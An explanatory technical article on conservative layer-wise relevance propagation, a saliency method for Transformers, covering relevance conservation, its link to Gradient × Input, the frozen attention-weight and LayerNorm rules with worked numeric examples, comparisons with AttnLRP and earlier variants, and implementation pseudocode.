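# Conservative layer-wise relevance propagation: how the saliency method works and whether it helps people judge model outputs

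## Relevance scores and the rule that they must add up

Conservative layer-wise relevance propagation is a method for explaining individual outputs of a Transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models and many image models. It gives each word or image patch in the input a number that estimates how much that piece contributed to the output. Colouring the input by these numbers produces a saliency map, a display of each part's estimated importance to the output. *XAI for Transformers* (Ali, Schnake and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method as a repair to layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an older family of methods that pass an output score backwards through a network, layer by layer, following stated rules for how to divide it.

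People want such maps because a neural network gives an answer without reasons. A network that labels a film review "positive" computes that label through millions of multiplications, and nobody can read a reason off them. Samek, Arras and colleagues mention two uses for an explanation in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*. A developer can use it to discover that a model has learned the wrong strategy, and a professional such as a doctor can use it to check a prediction before acting on it. The developer can look for a pattern in maps from thousands of inputs, while the doctor needs to know whether the answer for a single case is right. Pafla, Larson and Hancock studied the second use in 2024 by showing conservative LRP maps to people who were judging correct and incorrect AI answers.

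### Sensitivity and contribution

The gradient is the slope of a model's output with respect to an input, such as a word or pixel. It measures how much the output would change if that input changed slightly. Relevance is meant to capture how much the input contributed to the output the model actually produced. It is the share of an output score that a propagation method assigns to a neuron, word or pixel. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2016) describe this as the difference between explaining a local variation of a function and explaining its whole value, i.e. why it came out at that value and not at zero.

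LRP's inventors illustrate the distinction with a photograph that a network classifies as "scooter". The gradient is large on stretches of empty street because painting motorbike-like shapes there would raise the score, even though nothing there suggests a scooter. The LRP map concentrates on the scooter itself. The example illustrates the distinction well, but the maps are judged only by eye, and the inventors drew them with a variant of LRP that handles positive and negative contributions separately. Conservative LRP builds on a simpler rule, so the clean scooter map is no guide to how its maps will look.

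The distinction is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the products. An input's contribution is its value times its weight, and its sensitivity is the weight alone (or the weight squared, in some versions). A feature that has a large weight but is absent from the image therefore has a high sensitivity score and contributes nothing.

### Sharing a score backwards

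Bach, Binder and colleagues extended this idea of contribution from one sum to a whole network in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). A typical neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a learned weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the result through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

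LRP starts once the network has produced its output. The output neuron gets a relevance equal to its own score, usually the raw score before any conversion to a probability. Each neuron's relevance then splits among its inputs in proportion to what each of them added to the neuron's sum. Write xᵢ for the value of input i, wᵢⱼ for the weight connecting it to neuron j, zⱼ for the neuron's sum including the bias, and Rⱼ for the relevance the neuron already has. The relevance of input i is then

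Rᵢ = Σⱼ (xᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ

where the sum runs over all the neurons that input i feeds. The same step, repeated layer by layer, ends at the pixels or words.

A neuron with inputs 2 and 1, weights 3 and −1, and no bias outputs 6 − 1 = 5. The first input receives 6/5 of that output as relevance, which is 6, and the second receives −1/5, which is −1, so the relevances add up to 5. The gradient consists of the two weights, 3 and −1, which add up to 2 rather than to the output. Because relevance can be negative, one input can receive more than the whole output, as the first does here.

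Suppose a second neuron beside it has weights 1 and 1, so it outputs 3. If the network's final score is the first neuron's output plus twice the second's, the score is 5 + 6 = 11. The backward pass gives the first neuron relevance 5 and the second 6. The first passes down 6 and −1, as before. The second divides its 6 in the ratio 2 to 1, passing down 4 and 2. The inputs end up with 10 and 1, which again add up to 11. The second input's relevance is 1 because it counted against the score in the first neuron (−1) and for it in the second (+2).

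Conservation requires that the relevance entering a layer equal the relevance leaving it. When this holds at every layer, the input scores add up to the output score, so a viewer can read each score on the output's scale. In real networks, conservation holds only approximately. For example, if the neuron above had a bias of 1, its sum would be 6, but the rule would still assign 6 and −1 to the inputs, for a total of 5. The bias would absorb the remaining 1. Bach and colleagues allow this remainder to be spread over the inputs but do not require it.

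The rule can also assign absurdly large relevance scores when a neuron's contributions nearly cancel. Suppose the contributions are 6 and −5.9, which sum to 0.1, and the neuron's relevance is 1. The rule then assigns 60 and −59 to the inputs, which still sum to 1. The 2015 paper addresses this by pushing the denominator away from zero by a small constant ε. (Later literature calls the plain rule LRP-0 and this one LRP-ε.) With ε set to 1, the two inputs get about 5.5 and −5.4. These sum to about 0.09 instead of 1, so relevance is no longer conserved, and a very large ε would absorb all of it. LRP has many other rules, and Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, treat choosing a rule for each layer as part of applying the method.

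Conservation on its own is a weak demand. Bach and colleagues warn of this early on, with a deliberately bad rule that shares the score according to the absolute size of each contribution and ignores the sign. Here is that rule applied to the neuron with output 5:

| Input value | Gradient | Relevance (basic rule) | Share by absolute size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 4.29 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | 0.71 |
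| Sum | 2 | 5 | 5 |

The last column conserves relevance, but it shows the second input as supporting an output that it lowered. Any number of sharing schemes conserve relevance, so conservation alone can't distinguish a sensible scheme from a silly one.

### Gradient × Input

A simpler method, Gradient × Input, multiplies each input's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that input. It gives the same scores as LRP in both examples. For the single neuron, the scores are 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 × −1 = −1. For the two-neuron network, the gradients are 5 and 1, so the scores are 2 × 5 = 10 and 1 × 1 = 1.

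*Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) explains this match. It showed that LRP reduces to Gradient × Input when the activation functions are piecewise linear, as ReLU is, provided that the bias is in the denominator and ε shrinks to zero. If a neuron's relevance is its sum times a gradient, Rⱼ = zⱼgⱼ, then zⱼ cancels in the sharing rule, which leaves xᵢ times the sum of wᵢⱼgⱼ. By the chain rule, that sum is the gradient one layer down, so the same form holds there and in every layer back to the input.

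The two methods differ when the activation function is curved. Ancona and colleagues (2017) showed in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that, at each activation function, LRP uses the ratio of the function's output to its input, while the gradient uses the function's slope. For ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 1 when the neuron is active, and an inactive neuron passes on nothing. For tanh at an input of 2, the ratio is about 0.48 and the slope about 0.07, so LRP passes on nearly seven times as much.

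Ali and colleagues lean on this link. They write Gradient × Input as a sharing rule that works for any component with inputs xᵢ and outputs yⱼ:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · (xᵢ/yⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

Here ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ is the slope of one output with respect to one input. With this form, anyone can check whether a single component of a network conserves relevance by comparing the total relevance on each side of it. In a ReLU network, only the biases cause a shortfall. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026) restates a result from Srinivas and Fleuret that Gradient × Input plus an aggregated bias term exactly equals the output.

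Gradient × Input has two known weaknesses, and LRP-0 shares both wherever the two methods give the same scores. First, it measures everything against an implicit reference point of zero, which *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) also notes for LRP in ReLU networks. Second, an input of zero always scores zero. Bach and colleagues observe that part of the evidence for a handwritten "1" is the absence of a horizontal bar at the top, which would make it a "7". If blank pixels have the value zero, Gradient × Input cannot count that absence as evidence.

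The other weakness is noise. In deep networks the gradient can fluctuate wildly between nearby inputs, and Samek, Arras and colleagues advise using LRP-0 only for simple functions such as the top layers of an image classifier. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) also calls LRP-0 noisy for deep networks and prefers LRP-ε, which no longer matches Gradient × Input. But *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) argues that Gradient × Input involves no fraction and so needs no stabilising, whereas ε is a somewhat arbitrary number that may itself add noise or dampen the scores. This matters because conservative LRP uses Gradient × Input throughout the network, with two modifications. Advice drawn from image classifiers would count against that choice, but only tests on Transformers can show whether the advice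 applies to them.

### The parts of a Transformer

A Transformer works on tokens, which in text are words or fragments of words and in images are typically small square patches. Each token enters as an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The relevance of a token is the sum of the relevances of the numbers in its list. (The zero reference becomes rather odd at this point, since a list of zeros need not correspond to any word.)

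The characteristic component is the attention head, which lets tokens draw on one another. For each token it builds a new representation as a weighted mix of the tokens in the sequence:

yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼ xᵢ

The pᵢⱼ are the attention weights, which determine how much token i contributes to the new representation of token j. The head computes them afresh for every input. It derives one list of numbers, the query, from the token it is updating, and another, the key, from each token it might draw on. It multiplies query and key together to get a matching score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. With two tokens and matching scores of 2 and 1, for instance, the weights are about 0.73 and 0.27. Each token so enters the result twice, once as material in the mix and once through the weights. (In full, a head also applies a further learned matrix to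 the tokens, which Ali and colleagues treat as a separate linear layer.)

The network uses residual additions around the attention heads and other layers, adding each layer's input to its output. The basic rule covers these additions because they are ordinary sums. If the input contributes 4 and the layer's output contributes 1, relevance splits 4 to 1 between them.

LayerNorm keeps a vector of activations in a steady range by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so 1, 3 and 5 become roughly −1.22, 0 and 1.22. A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. Papers also write this constant as ε, but it is unrelated to the ε in LRP-ε. A learned rescaling and shift usually follow the normalization.

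Unlike the example neuron's fixed weights of 3 and −1, attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor depend on the inputs, and these are the two places where Gradient × Input stops conserving relevance.

### What "conservative" means, and what else the method is called

"Conservative" has the sense it has in physics, where a conserved quantity is one whose total stays fixed. It does not mean that the method is cautious, marks fewer words than its rivals, or assigns less relevance when the model's prediction is uncertain. Conservation has been part of LRP from the start, since Bach and colleagues defined the approach by the conservation equation. The 2022 variant restores this property for Transformers by treating the attention weights and the LayerNorm scale as constants. Integrated gradients, a method that averages gradients along a path from a baseline input to the real one, is designed to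 have the same property, under the name "completeness". So are Shapley values, which come from game theory, where the property is called "efficiency".

Ali and colleagues call their method LRP (AH+LN) because it changes how LRP handles attention heads and LayerNorm. LRP (AH) and LRP (LN) each make only one of these changes. The full method is also called CP-LRP, for conservative propagation, or con-LRP.

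Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024) credit the 2022 method with a considerable improvement but object that it only stops relevance from flowing through softmax and normalisation. They derive new rules for those operations in a separate method, AttnLRP.

*Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (Otsuki, Iida and colleagues, 2024) has a similar title but describes a different method, so results for one are not evidence about the other. ResNet is an image network without attention heads, and the paper addresses how to divide relevance where a residual connection (which it calls a skip connection) rejoins the main path. Its method divides the relevance in proportion to the absolute size of the two signals. If the skip connection carries 4 and the block adds −1, a relevance of 3 splits into 2.4 and 0.6, where the basic rule would give 4 and −1. Both splits conserve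 the total, but the block counts as helping under the first and hurting under the second.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Researchers commonly judge saliency maps by two standards, faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how well a map reflects what the model used, and plausibility is how well it matches what people think is important. Samek, Arras and colleagues hold that an explanation is useless if it fails to highlight the features the model used, so damaging the highlighted features should make the prediction worse. They list conservation as one aspect of faithfulness, but the last column of the table above shows that it is not the only one. Achtibat and colleagues require a faithful decomposition both to add up and to follow the original function as closely as possible.

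A faithful map can be implausible, and a plausible one can be unfaithful. One model that won an image-recognition competition turned out to recognise horses by a copyright tag on the photographs. A map of one of its predictions that highlighted the tag and not the horse would be faithful but implausible. A map that traced the horse's head and legs would look far more sensible but would misrepresent how the model recognised the horse. Someone who saw only the two maps could not tell which was faithful, and would probably prefer the second.

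A faithful map can also mislead people who use it to judge the model's answer. The photographs did show horses, so a viewer who saw from the map that the model had bad grounds for its label, and concluded that the label was wrong, would have rejected a correct answer.

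## How conservative LRP differs from standard relevance propagation

In a Transformer, the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor depend on the input, so a word can affect the output both by being multiplied and by changing a multiplier. Ali and colleagues worked out how Gradient × Input handles the effect of changing a multiplier, and replaced the rule in attention and LayerNorm, the two components where it badly distorts the total relevance.

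### A test for single components

Take one component with inputs xᵢ and outputs yⱼ, and let f be the network's final score. Gradient × Input gives each output the relevance yⱼ · ∂f/∂yⱼ, and by the chain rule the inputs together receive

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ (Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ) · ∂f/∂yⱼ

The right-hand side equals the total output relevance if the bracket equals yⱼ. The bracket measures how fast yⱼ grows when all the inputs grow in the same proportion. So if raising every input by 1% raises each output by 1%, the component passes. (Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous of degree one.) Ali and colleagues use this argument only for one step inside LayerNorm, but it sorts the other components too:

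| Component | Effect on the output of raising every input by 1% | Total relevance passed down |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum without a bias | 1% | all of it |
| ReLU | 1% | all of it |
| Residual addition | 1% | all of it |
| Product of two inputs | about 2% | twice as much |
| LayerNorm | almost none | almost none |
| Attention head | depends on the input | depends on the input |

Residual additions conserve relevance because they are ordinary sums, even when a complicated layer produced one of the terms. Biases and the curved activation functions that many Transformers use in place of ReLU do not conserve it, and the two new rules do not correct for either.

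### Why relevance nearly vanishes in LayerNorm

With m for the mean, v for the variance and ε for the tiny constant in the divisor, the core of LayerNorm is

yᵢ = (xᵢ − m) / √(ε + v)

If every activation entering layer normalization doubles, the centred values double and so does the divisor, apart from the ε, so the normalized output hardly changes. Gradient × Input adds up the responses to this kind of proportional change, so its total has to be close to zero. The learned rescaling and shift that follow are an ordinary linear layer and can be treated separately.

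The exact factor takes a few steps. Write cᵢ for the centred value xᵢ − m and s for the divisor √(ε + v). Centring is a weighted sum without a bias, so it passes the test and only the division matters. Each output is yⱼ = cⱼ/s, and s depends on all the centred values because v is the average of their squares. Differentiating gives

∂yⱼ/∂cᵢ = δᵢⱼ/s − cᵢcⱼ/(N·s³)

where N is how many numbers LayerNorm normalizes together, and δᵢⱼ is 1 if i and j are the same and 0 otherwise. The first term comes from the numerator, the second from the divisor. Now multiply by cᵢ and add up over i. Since the squared cᵢ average to v, the result is

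Σᵢ cᵢ · ∂yⱼ/∂cᵢ = cⱼ/s − cⱼ·v/s³ = yⱼ · (1 − v/(ε + v))

The last factor is the same for every output, so it comes out of the sum:

Σᵢ R(xᵢ) = (1 − v/(ε + v)) · Σⱼ R(yⱼ)

This is the second of the paper's two propositions. The factor can also be written ε/(ε + v). Achtibat and colleagues use the example of ε = 10⁻⁶ and a variance of 1, for which about one millionth of the relevance remains. Relevance would be approximately conserved only if ε were far larger than the variance, which would defeat the purpose of the layer. Ali and colleagues plot the relevance before and after a LayerNorm and call the result a "relevance collapse".

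A two-input example shows the complete collapse. Let x = (1, 3), let ε be practically 0, and let the rest of the network compute f = −y₁ + 2y₂. The mean is 2 and the variance is 1, so y = (−1, 1) and f = 3, with relevance 1 for y₁ and 2 for y₂. LayerNorm turns any two numbers into −1 and 1 whenever the first is smaller, so a slight change to either input doesn't change y. Both gradients are therefore zero, and Gradient × Input assigns both inputs a relevance of 0, even though f is 3.

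With three or more numbers, the individual scores are usually nonzero, but they add up to zero. For x = (1, 2, 6) and f = y₃, the output is about 1.39 and Gradient × Input gives 0.04, −0.11 and 0.07. These scores are also of very little use for explaining where the 1.39 came from, since the middle number has the largest score in absolute value.

How much this affects a whole Transformer depends partly on where the LayerNorm sits. Some models normalize at the start of each attention or feed-forward block, so the residual connection carries its share of the relevance around the LayerNorm. Models of the BERT family normalize after the block, so all the relevance has to pass through the LayerNorm.

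### The LayerNorm rule

Ali and colleagues treat the scale α = 1/√(ε + v) as a constant. Whatever value it took for this input, it keeps. LayerNorm then becomes a weighted sum with fixed weights,

yⱼ = α · Σᵢ xᵢ · (δᵢⱼ − 1/N)

and the standard LRP rule for weighted sums applies to it:

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ [ xᵢ(δᵢⱼ − 1/N) / Σₖ xₖ(δₖⱼ − 1/N) ] · R(yⱼ)

The scale α cancels because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. The rule conserves relevance because, for each output j, the numerators summed over i equal the denominator. The fractions therefore sum to 1, and the inputs together receive exactly R(yⱼ) from that output. Summed over all outputs, the relevance the inputs receive equals the total relevance of the outputs.

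In the example with x = (1, 3), the weights are ½ and −½. For the first output, the two inputs contribute 0.5 and −1.5, which sum to −1. Dividing by this sum gives shares of −0.5 and 1.5, which are also the relevances because R(y₁) = 1. For the second output, the contributions are −0.5 and 1.5, which sum to 1, so multiplying them by R(y₂) = 2 gives relevances of −1 and 3. Adding the relevances from both outputs gives the inputs −1.5 and 4.5, for a total of 3.

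| Input x | Score f | Gradient × Input | Conservative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 3 | 0, 0 (sum 0) | −1.5, 4.5 (sum 3) |
| (1, 2, 6) | 1.39 | 0.04, −0.11, 0.07 (sum 0) | −0.15, −0.31, 1.85 (sum 1.39) |

In the second row, the conservative rule puts nearly all the weight on the 6, which is where the output y₃ gets its size.

The scores have the right total, but each one still depends on the zero reference point inherited from Gradient × Input. Suppose we add 10 to both numbers in the first example, so that x = (11, 13). LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so its output is unchanged and f is still 3. The conservative scores become −16.5 and 19.5. They still sum to 3, but a shift that the layer discards has made them several times larger in magnitude. RMSNorm, the variant in the Llama models, doesn't subtract the mean and so avoids this. With its divisor held constant, each output's relevance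 goes entirely to the input in the same position.

Achtibat and colleagues call holding the scale constant a heuristic, but they also derive it from Deep Taylor Decomposition, an older theory of relevance rules. That theory approximates a function by a straight line around a reference point and uses the line to share out relevance. Ordinary Gradient × Input uses the actual input as the reference point, where the divisor's response cancels the numerator's. Achtibat and colleagues use zero instead. There, the slope of cⱼ/s with respect to any other centred value is zero, so cⱼ receives all the relevance of yⱼ. This matches the 2022 rule for the division, and the centring step then shares relevance as any weighted sum does. The derivation gives the rule a justification beyond producing the desired sum, but that justification depends on the choice of reference point.

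The 2022 paper incorrectly describes N in the LayerNorm rule as the number of tokens in the input sequence. LayerNorm in Transformers normally takes its mean and variance over the features of a single token, so N should be the number of features per token. For the smaller of the two BERT models in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, that is 768, whatever the length of the sentence. The error does not affect the proofs above, which hold for any group of N numbers, or software that only freezes the divisor, which uses the same mean as the model. But if someone programmed the fraction by hand with N as the sentence length, the rule would move relevance between tokens at a step where the model does not mix them.

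### Where attention heads go wrong

The weights in an attention head's sum, yⱼ = Σᵢ pᵢⱼxᵢ, depend on the matching scores qᵢⱼ:

pᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(qₖⱼ)

Each matching score is the product of a key token xᵢ and a query token x′ⱼ, with learned matrices between them and a fixed scaling factor. The prime indicates that queries may come from a different sequence than the keys, as when a translation model attends to the source sentence. In self-attention the two sequences are the same, so each token receives relevance both as a key and as a query.

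If all the tokens grow by a small fraction t, the output yⱼ changes for three reasons. First, the vectors being mixed grow, which adds t·yⱼ to the output. Conservation requires this change, and the head would satisfy conservation if it were the only one. But the keys also grow, which adds t·qᵢⱼ to every matching score, and the queries grow, which adds t·qᵢⱼ again.

A change in the matching scores affects the weights according to

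change in pᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ · (change in qᵢⱼ − weighted average change)

where the average uses the attention weights themselves. A token gains weight only if its score rises by more than the average. Put t·qᵢⱼ in for the change in the score, and write q̄ⱼ for the weighted average score. The output then moves by

t · Σᵢ pᵢⱼ(qᵢⱼ − q̄ⱼ)xᵢ = t · Covⱼ(q, x)

This is the covariance between matching scores and tokens, with the attention weights serving as probabilities. It is positive for a feature if the tokens that match best also have the higher values there. Since the keys and the queries each produce it once, the totals satisfy

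Σᵢ R(xᵢ) + Σⱼ R(x′ⱼ) = Σⱼ R(yⱼ) + 2 · Σⱼ Covⱼ(q, x) · ∂f/∂yⱼ

(For tokens with many features, the last product means multiplying feature by feature and adding up.) This is the paper's first proposition. Ali and colleagues state it under the assumption that the scores and the tokens average to zero under the attention weights, and they put a longer equation without the assumption in an appendix. The assumption turns out to be unnecessary. The two leftover terms in the longer equation are

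E[(q − E[q])·x] and E[q·(x − E[x])]

and each of them is the covariance whatever the averages are.

The extra term disappears if all the matching scores are equal, if one token takes practically all the weight, or if the tokens are identical. Otherwise there is little reason to expect it to be zero, because the model computes the scores from the same tokens they are compared with. Attention heads inflate the total relevance on some inputs and shrink it on others, whereas LayerNorm loses nearly all of it on nearly every input. Ali and colleagues point out that some heads may therefore count for too much in the explanation and others for too little.

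An example with scalar tokens shows this. Suppose the tokens are 2 and 0, the query is 1, and the learned factor makes the matching scores ln 3 (about 1.10) and 0. Softmax gives the weights ¾ and ¼, so the output, which we take as f, is ¾ · 2 + ¼ · 0 = 1.5.

The first token affects the output directly at a rate of 0.75. Increasing it also raises its matching score and therefore its weight, which adds about 0.21 to that rate. Its gradient is therefore about 0.96, and multiplying by its value of 2 gives a Gradient × Input score of about 1.91. The second token has value 0 and scores 0. The query scores 0.41 because a larger query would increase the first token's weight. The scores sum to 2.32, but the output is 1.5. The surplus of 0.82 is twice the covariance of 0.41.

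With a query of −1, the matching scores are −ln 3 and 0, the weights swap, and the output is 0.5. The first token then scores 0.09 and the query scores −0.41. These add up to −0.32, even though the output is positive.

### The attention rule

The remedy has the same form as in LayerNorm. Ali and colleagues regard the attention weights as constants, which makes the head a weighted sum of the tokens with weights pᵢⱼ. The standard rule then gives

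R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ [ xᵢpᵢⱼ / Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ ] · R(yⱼ)

For tokens with many features, the rule applies to each feature separately. Relevance is conserved as before, because the numerators sum over i to the denominator, so each output passes on exactly the relevance it has. In the example, the first token receives 1.5, and the second token and the query receive 0. When the query is −1, the first token receives 0.5 and the other two still receive 0.

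Queries and keys receive no relevance because they affect the output only through the attention weights, which conservative LRP treats as constants. The token at the query position can still receive relevance, because in self-attention its value vector is usually part of the weighted sum, and the residual connection carries its representation past the head. It gets no credit for influencing the attention weights, and faithfulness tests are needed to judge whether that is a flaw.

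### Why frozen multipliers give the same scores

Nobody needs to program either fraction. The slope of a weighted sum with respect to one of its inputs is that input's weight. So if the attention weights are constants, ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ = pᵢⱼ, and Gradient × Input, written as a sharing rule, becomes

R(xᵢ) = Σⱼ pᵢⱼ · (xᵢ/yⱼ) · R(yⱼ)

Since yⱼ is Σₖ xₖpₖⱼ, this is the attention rule. For LayerNorm, the slope is α(δᵢⱼ − 1/N) and yⱼ is α · Σₖ xₖ(δₖⱼ − 1/N), so α cancels and the LayerNorm rule appears. (The match has one gap. If some yⱼ is exactly zero, the fraction is undefined, while the gradient with frozen multipliers still gives finite scores that add up correctly.)

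The software runs the model, then computes the gradient while treating the attention weights and the LayerNorm divisor as constants, which programmers call detaching them. It then multiplies each gradient by its input. Detaching changes the gradient but not the model's output. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* proves the equivalence for each type of layer, including activation functions, and reports finding no complete set of such proofs in earlier work.

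*HiLRP* (2026), a method for vision Transformers, still detaches the LayerNorm divisor and the attention weights, and it adds other rules for the remaining layers. Its algorithm also stops if it finds a normalization layer running without the change. This is a sensible precaution because, as the factor derived above shows, a single unpatched LayerNorm can wipe out the total relevance.

The frozen head matches the true output at the actual input but has a different slope. It is therefore not "a locally linear expansion", as Ali and colleagues call it, in the usual sense of the straight line that best follows a function near a point. In the example with output 1.5, raising the first token from 2 to 2.1 raises the true output by about 0.096, while the frozen head, with its fixed weight of ¾, gives an increase of 0.075. Conservative LRP makes the same swap that LRP makes for tanh, where it uses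 the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. Its scores divide up the output the model produced and are a poor guide to what small edits would do.

Every method that splits a Transformer's score into parts has to simplify the model somewhere. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* contrasts this simplification with gradient methods, which leave the model unchanged but explain the slope of the score rather than the score itself. Like conservative LRP, ALTI-Logit, a 2023 method that follows contributions through the residual connections, treats the attention weights and the standard deviation as constants.

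### Earlier rules for gates and attention

The idea of giving a multiplier no relevance predates its use in Transformers. Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), which read a text one word at a time, control what they remember with gates. A gate is a number between 0 and 1, computed from the input, that multiplies a signal. In 2017 Leila Arras and colleagues proposed a rule for LSTMs that gives all the relevance of this product to the signal and none to the gate. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, whose first author is also Arras, names the rule "signal-take-all" and shows that the 2022 treatment of attention is the same rule with the attention weight as the gate. Ali and colleagues cite the LSTM work for its theoretical justification and because it gave better results than gradient-based methods. Their own contribution in the attention head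 was therefore to show what goes wrong there without the rule.

Others had tried to send relevance through the attention weights. Achtibat and colleagues credit Ding and colleagues with first applying LRP to attention layers, in 2017, and say that they applied the standard rule to the product of weights and tokens as if each factor were the only input. The problem is that this doubles the total relevance, as shown for a product in the table of components. In the example, the weights and the tokens each receive relevance totalling 1.5, which makes 3 for an output of 1.5.

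Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, took their version of LRP from Ding and colleagues but used it to find which attention heads mattered in translation models. They measured how much each head in the encoder, the half of the model that reads the source sentence, contributed to the model's top-scoring output. In each layer, a few heads contributed far more than the others. Many of these had a recognisable function, such as attending to the neighbouring word or linking a verb to its object.

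They then removed heads with a separate method that learns, during further training, which heads the model can do without. This method removed heads with a clear positional or grammatical function last. In one English–Russian model, keeping 10 of the 48 encoder heads was enough to stay within 0.15 points of the full model on BLEU, a standard measure of overlap with human translations. The removal method didn't use relevance, so its agreement with the relevance ranking counts in favour of that ranking. The agreement also suggests that an LRP variant can rank heads usefully without conserving relevance properly. Comparing heads within a layer is a less demanding use of the scores than dividing an output among words.

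A later version by Voita and colleagues, in 2021, and one by Chefer and colleagues in the same year came closer to conservation by other means. According to Achtibat and colleagues, the versions differed as follows:

| Version | Product of weights and tokens | Softmax | Division in LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding 2017 | standard rule on both factors | apparently passes each weight's relevance to its matching score | no rule |
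| Voita 2021 | rule for positive contributions only, on both factors | gradient-based shares, with the remainder spread evenly | gradient-based shares, with the remainder spread evenly |
| Chefer 2021 | standard rule on both factors, then rescaling | passes each weight's relevance to its matching score | passes relevance straight through |
| Ali 2022 | standard rule on the tokens only | no relevance reaches it | passes relevance straight through |

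("Apparently" because Ding and colleagues did not discuss softmax, and Achtibat and colleagues infer the rule from their handling of other functions.)

Chefer and colleagues corrected the doubling by rescaling the scores afterward. This restores the sum, but *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* calls the result artificial. The objection seems fair because, as the rule based on absolute size showed, a correct total is easy to get and proves little. The Chefer method then combined the relevance scores with attention gradients and kept only the positive part, so the scores in the final map no longer summed to the output and could not show which words counted against the answer.

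The softmax column doesn't show a more practical problem. A token with a matching score of exactly 0 still gets a positive attention weight, like the ¼ in the example. The score is a sum of products of key and query features, and these products cancel when the score is 0. If the attention weight passes relevance on to the score, the standard rule divides by that sum. The safety constant prevents a division by zero, but it is so small that the resulting relevance scores are enormous.

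Achtibat and colleagues illustrate this with a passage about Mount Everest and a question about how high an expedition climbed in 1922. For the first digit after "8," in the model's answer, conservative LRP and their own method gave relevance scores between −4 and 4. The two ways of passing relevance through the softmax, which they attribute to the earlier versions, gave scores as large as 10¹⁵, and the maps looked like random noise. This is only one passage, but the mechanism is general. The 2022 rule avoids the problem by keeping relevance out of the softmax.

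### Sending relevance through the weights after all

AttnLRP, the method of Achtibat and colleagues, splits the relevance of each product evenly between the attention weight and the token. Earlier work on LSTMs also used an even split. By contrast, *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains that conservative LRP treats the product as linear, so no relevance reaches the weights and the method needs no rule for softmax.

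Achtibat and colleagues, who developed AttnLRP, read the 2022 paper as holding that a linear approximation of a nonlinear function should have no bias term, so that all relevance reaches the inputs. They accept this for products and for RMSNorm, which return zero when their inputs are zero, but they disagree for softmax. When all its inputs are zero, softmax returns equal positive weights, so part of its output doesn't come from any input. AttnLRP's softmax rule therefore includes a bias term that absorbs that part.

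In the example, AttnLRP first gives 0.75 to the tokens and 0.75 to the weights. Its softmax rule, which amounts to Gradient × Input, passes about 0.21 from the weights' share to the first token's matching score, and the bias term absorbs the remaining 0.54. The 0.21 then splits evenly between the key and the query.

| Method | Token with value 2 | Token with value 0 | Query | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
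| Gradient × Input | 1.91 | 0 | 0.41 | 2.32 |
| Conservative LRP | 1.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.50 |
| AttnLRP | 0.85 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.96 |

Only conservative LRP distributes the whole output of 1.5 among the inputs. AttnLRP assigns the query some relevance for directing attention to the first token, but as a result, some of the relevance doesn't reach any input.

All three methods give the second token a score of 0 because its value is zero, although the token lowers the output. Without it, the first token would receive all the attention and the head would return 2 instead of 1.5.

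## Producing a readable saliency map from a Transformer

Conservative LRP requires two small edits to the model's code and then one ordinary gradient computation. Making the resulting numbers readable requires several more decisions, and most of them affect which words stand out.

### The computation

In the pseudocode below, E is a table with one row of numbers for each token.

```
# 1. in every attention head
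weights = softmax(matching_scores).detach()
output  = weights @ values

# 2. in every LayerNorm
divisor = sqrt(variance(x) + eps).detach()
output  = gain * (x - mean(x)) / divisor + shift

# 3. run the edited model and pick one raw output score
E = embeddings(tokens)        # including position information
E.requires_grad = True
score = model(E)[target]

# 4. one backward pass
score.backward()

# 5. one number per token
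relevance = (E * E.grad).sum(over embedding dimensions)

# 6. sum check
compare(relevance.sum(), score)
```

Steps 1 and 2 don't change the model's output, so the edited and original models should give identical scores. If the scores differ, the edit contains a mistake. Only the divisor in LayerNorm becomes a constant, and the mean keeps its gradient. In the earlier example with input (1, 3), detaching the mean as well would give relevances of −1 and 6, which add up to 5 instead of the score of 3.

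The gradient is computed with respect to the embeddings because tokens are integer labels, which software can't differentiate with respect to. Step 5 then sums each token's row into one number. Summing over the wrong dimension gives one number per embedding dimension instead of one per token.

Step 3 uses the model's raw score, not a probability. Achtibat and colleagues always remove the final softmax, and they note that its gradient vanishes when the model is nearly certain. A map computed from probabilities would therefore have the smallest relevance scores for the model's most confident outputs. Rescaling every map to the same range for display would hide this difference.

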